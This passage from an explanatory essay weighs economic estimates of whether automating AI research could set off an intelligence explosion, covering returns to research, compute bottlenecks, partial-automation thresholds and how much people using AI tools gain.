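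*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on limited historical data. These estimates favour acceleration, but Trammell's ceiling could change the outcome. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of effective researchers, it has no effect. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

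### Whether AI research has reached that point

AI does not yet do all AI research, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a question about partial automation. When a model improves slightly, does it speed up research enough to produce a further improvement of at least the same size? Progress accelerates without more people or computers if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

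(return to research) × (gain in research effort from a better model) × (gain in capability from better software)

They estimate the return to research, which corresponds to r, at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and find that this score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The product is therefore above 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

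Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold of 15 per cent. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with acceleration soon. It is also compatible with the higher estimates of r, which describe what would happen after AI had taken over the research.

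Acceleration might also be brief or narrow. If software for AI chips already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. AI may also get much better at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making programs run faster, without improving at the rest of science. A company's own software could then improve explosively while its AI remained far from out-inventing humanity in medicine or engineering.

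### The dispute over computing power

Researchers test new AI software by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. In 2025 economists and AI researchers disagreed about whether a fixed supply of computers would stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The answer depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, because a clever researcher may learn as much from one small test as a careless one does from ten large ones.

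Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily thought can replace computing in research. If σ is above 1, more thought can keep raising research output even when the number of computers is fixed, but if it is below 1, the number of computers limits output. Suppose thought and computing start out equally important and thought increases a thousandfold. Research effort then rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, but only twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

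Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to computers between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58. But the largest models also grew, and if useful experiments have to grow with them, each experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

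An explosion is possible under the first estimate if r is above 1. It would happen under the second only if progress could accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which would require ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Their data are too poor to settle the matter. They had 27 yearly observations, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 per cent of research and development computing went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If the true ratio changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong. The assumption affects the second value more, because it makes the number of large experiments a company can run the same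 every year.

A longer-lasting explosion could pay for more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback as well as feedback between fields of research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. It gives about 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for making more chips. These figures are judgements. Building chip factories also takes far longer than copying software.

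Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, found it plausible that AI able to replace most human labour would make the whole economy grow about ten times as fast. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged that none decisively ruled this out. But they thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how quickly land, energy and capital could become available, or how much superhuman abilities would be worth.

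### People who use AI tools

Comparing a superhuman AI with unaided people exaggerates its advantage, because people will have AI too. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

Suppose human judgement takes 10 per cent of project time, and AI does the other thinking a thousand times as fast as people. A fully independent AI would do the judging at that speed too.

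| Illustrative speed compared with unaided people | Experiments take 30% of time | No experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI tools | 2.5 times | 9.9 times |
| AI alone | 3.3 times | 1,000 times |
| AI alone compared with people with AI tools | 1.3 times | 101 times |

The independent AI gains little where everyone is waiting for experiments, but a great deal where human judgement is the only slow step left. This assumes its judgement is as good as a person's. If it isn't, people with AI may do better, as in the trial where agents did all the engineering but the original authors rejected their conclusions. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl stress in a later chapter on AI in science that results depend on scientists' expertise in using these tools, so the gain for people could also grow with practice.

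### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows how unequal their effects are:

| Input | Illustrative change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought, with 30% of time fixed | Thousandfold to millionfold | Research stays about 3.3 times as fast |
| Share of time that nobody can speed up | 30% to 3% | Research goes from 3.3 to 32 times as fast |
| Share of 10,000 attempts on 50 favourite ideas | 50% to 95% | Distinct finds fall from 995 to 439 |
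| λ/β, for a millionfold jump in effort | 1/3 to 1 | Long-run gain rises from a hundredfold to a millionfold |

The ratio λ/β has the largest effect, and when there is feedback it also determines whether growth accelerates. For a given field, the next most important input is the share of research that AI can neither do nor speed up. Beyond a certain point, making the AI think faster adds almost nothing.

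Companies could measure some of these inputs now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, to get a rough estimate of σ. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording when the extra agents start repeating each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination methods would show how far those methods can raise the ceiling.
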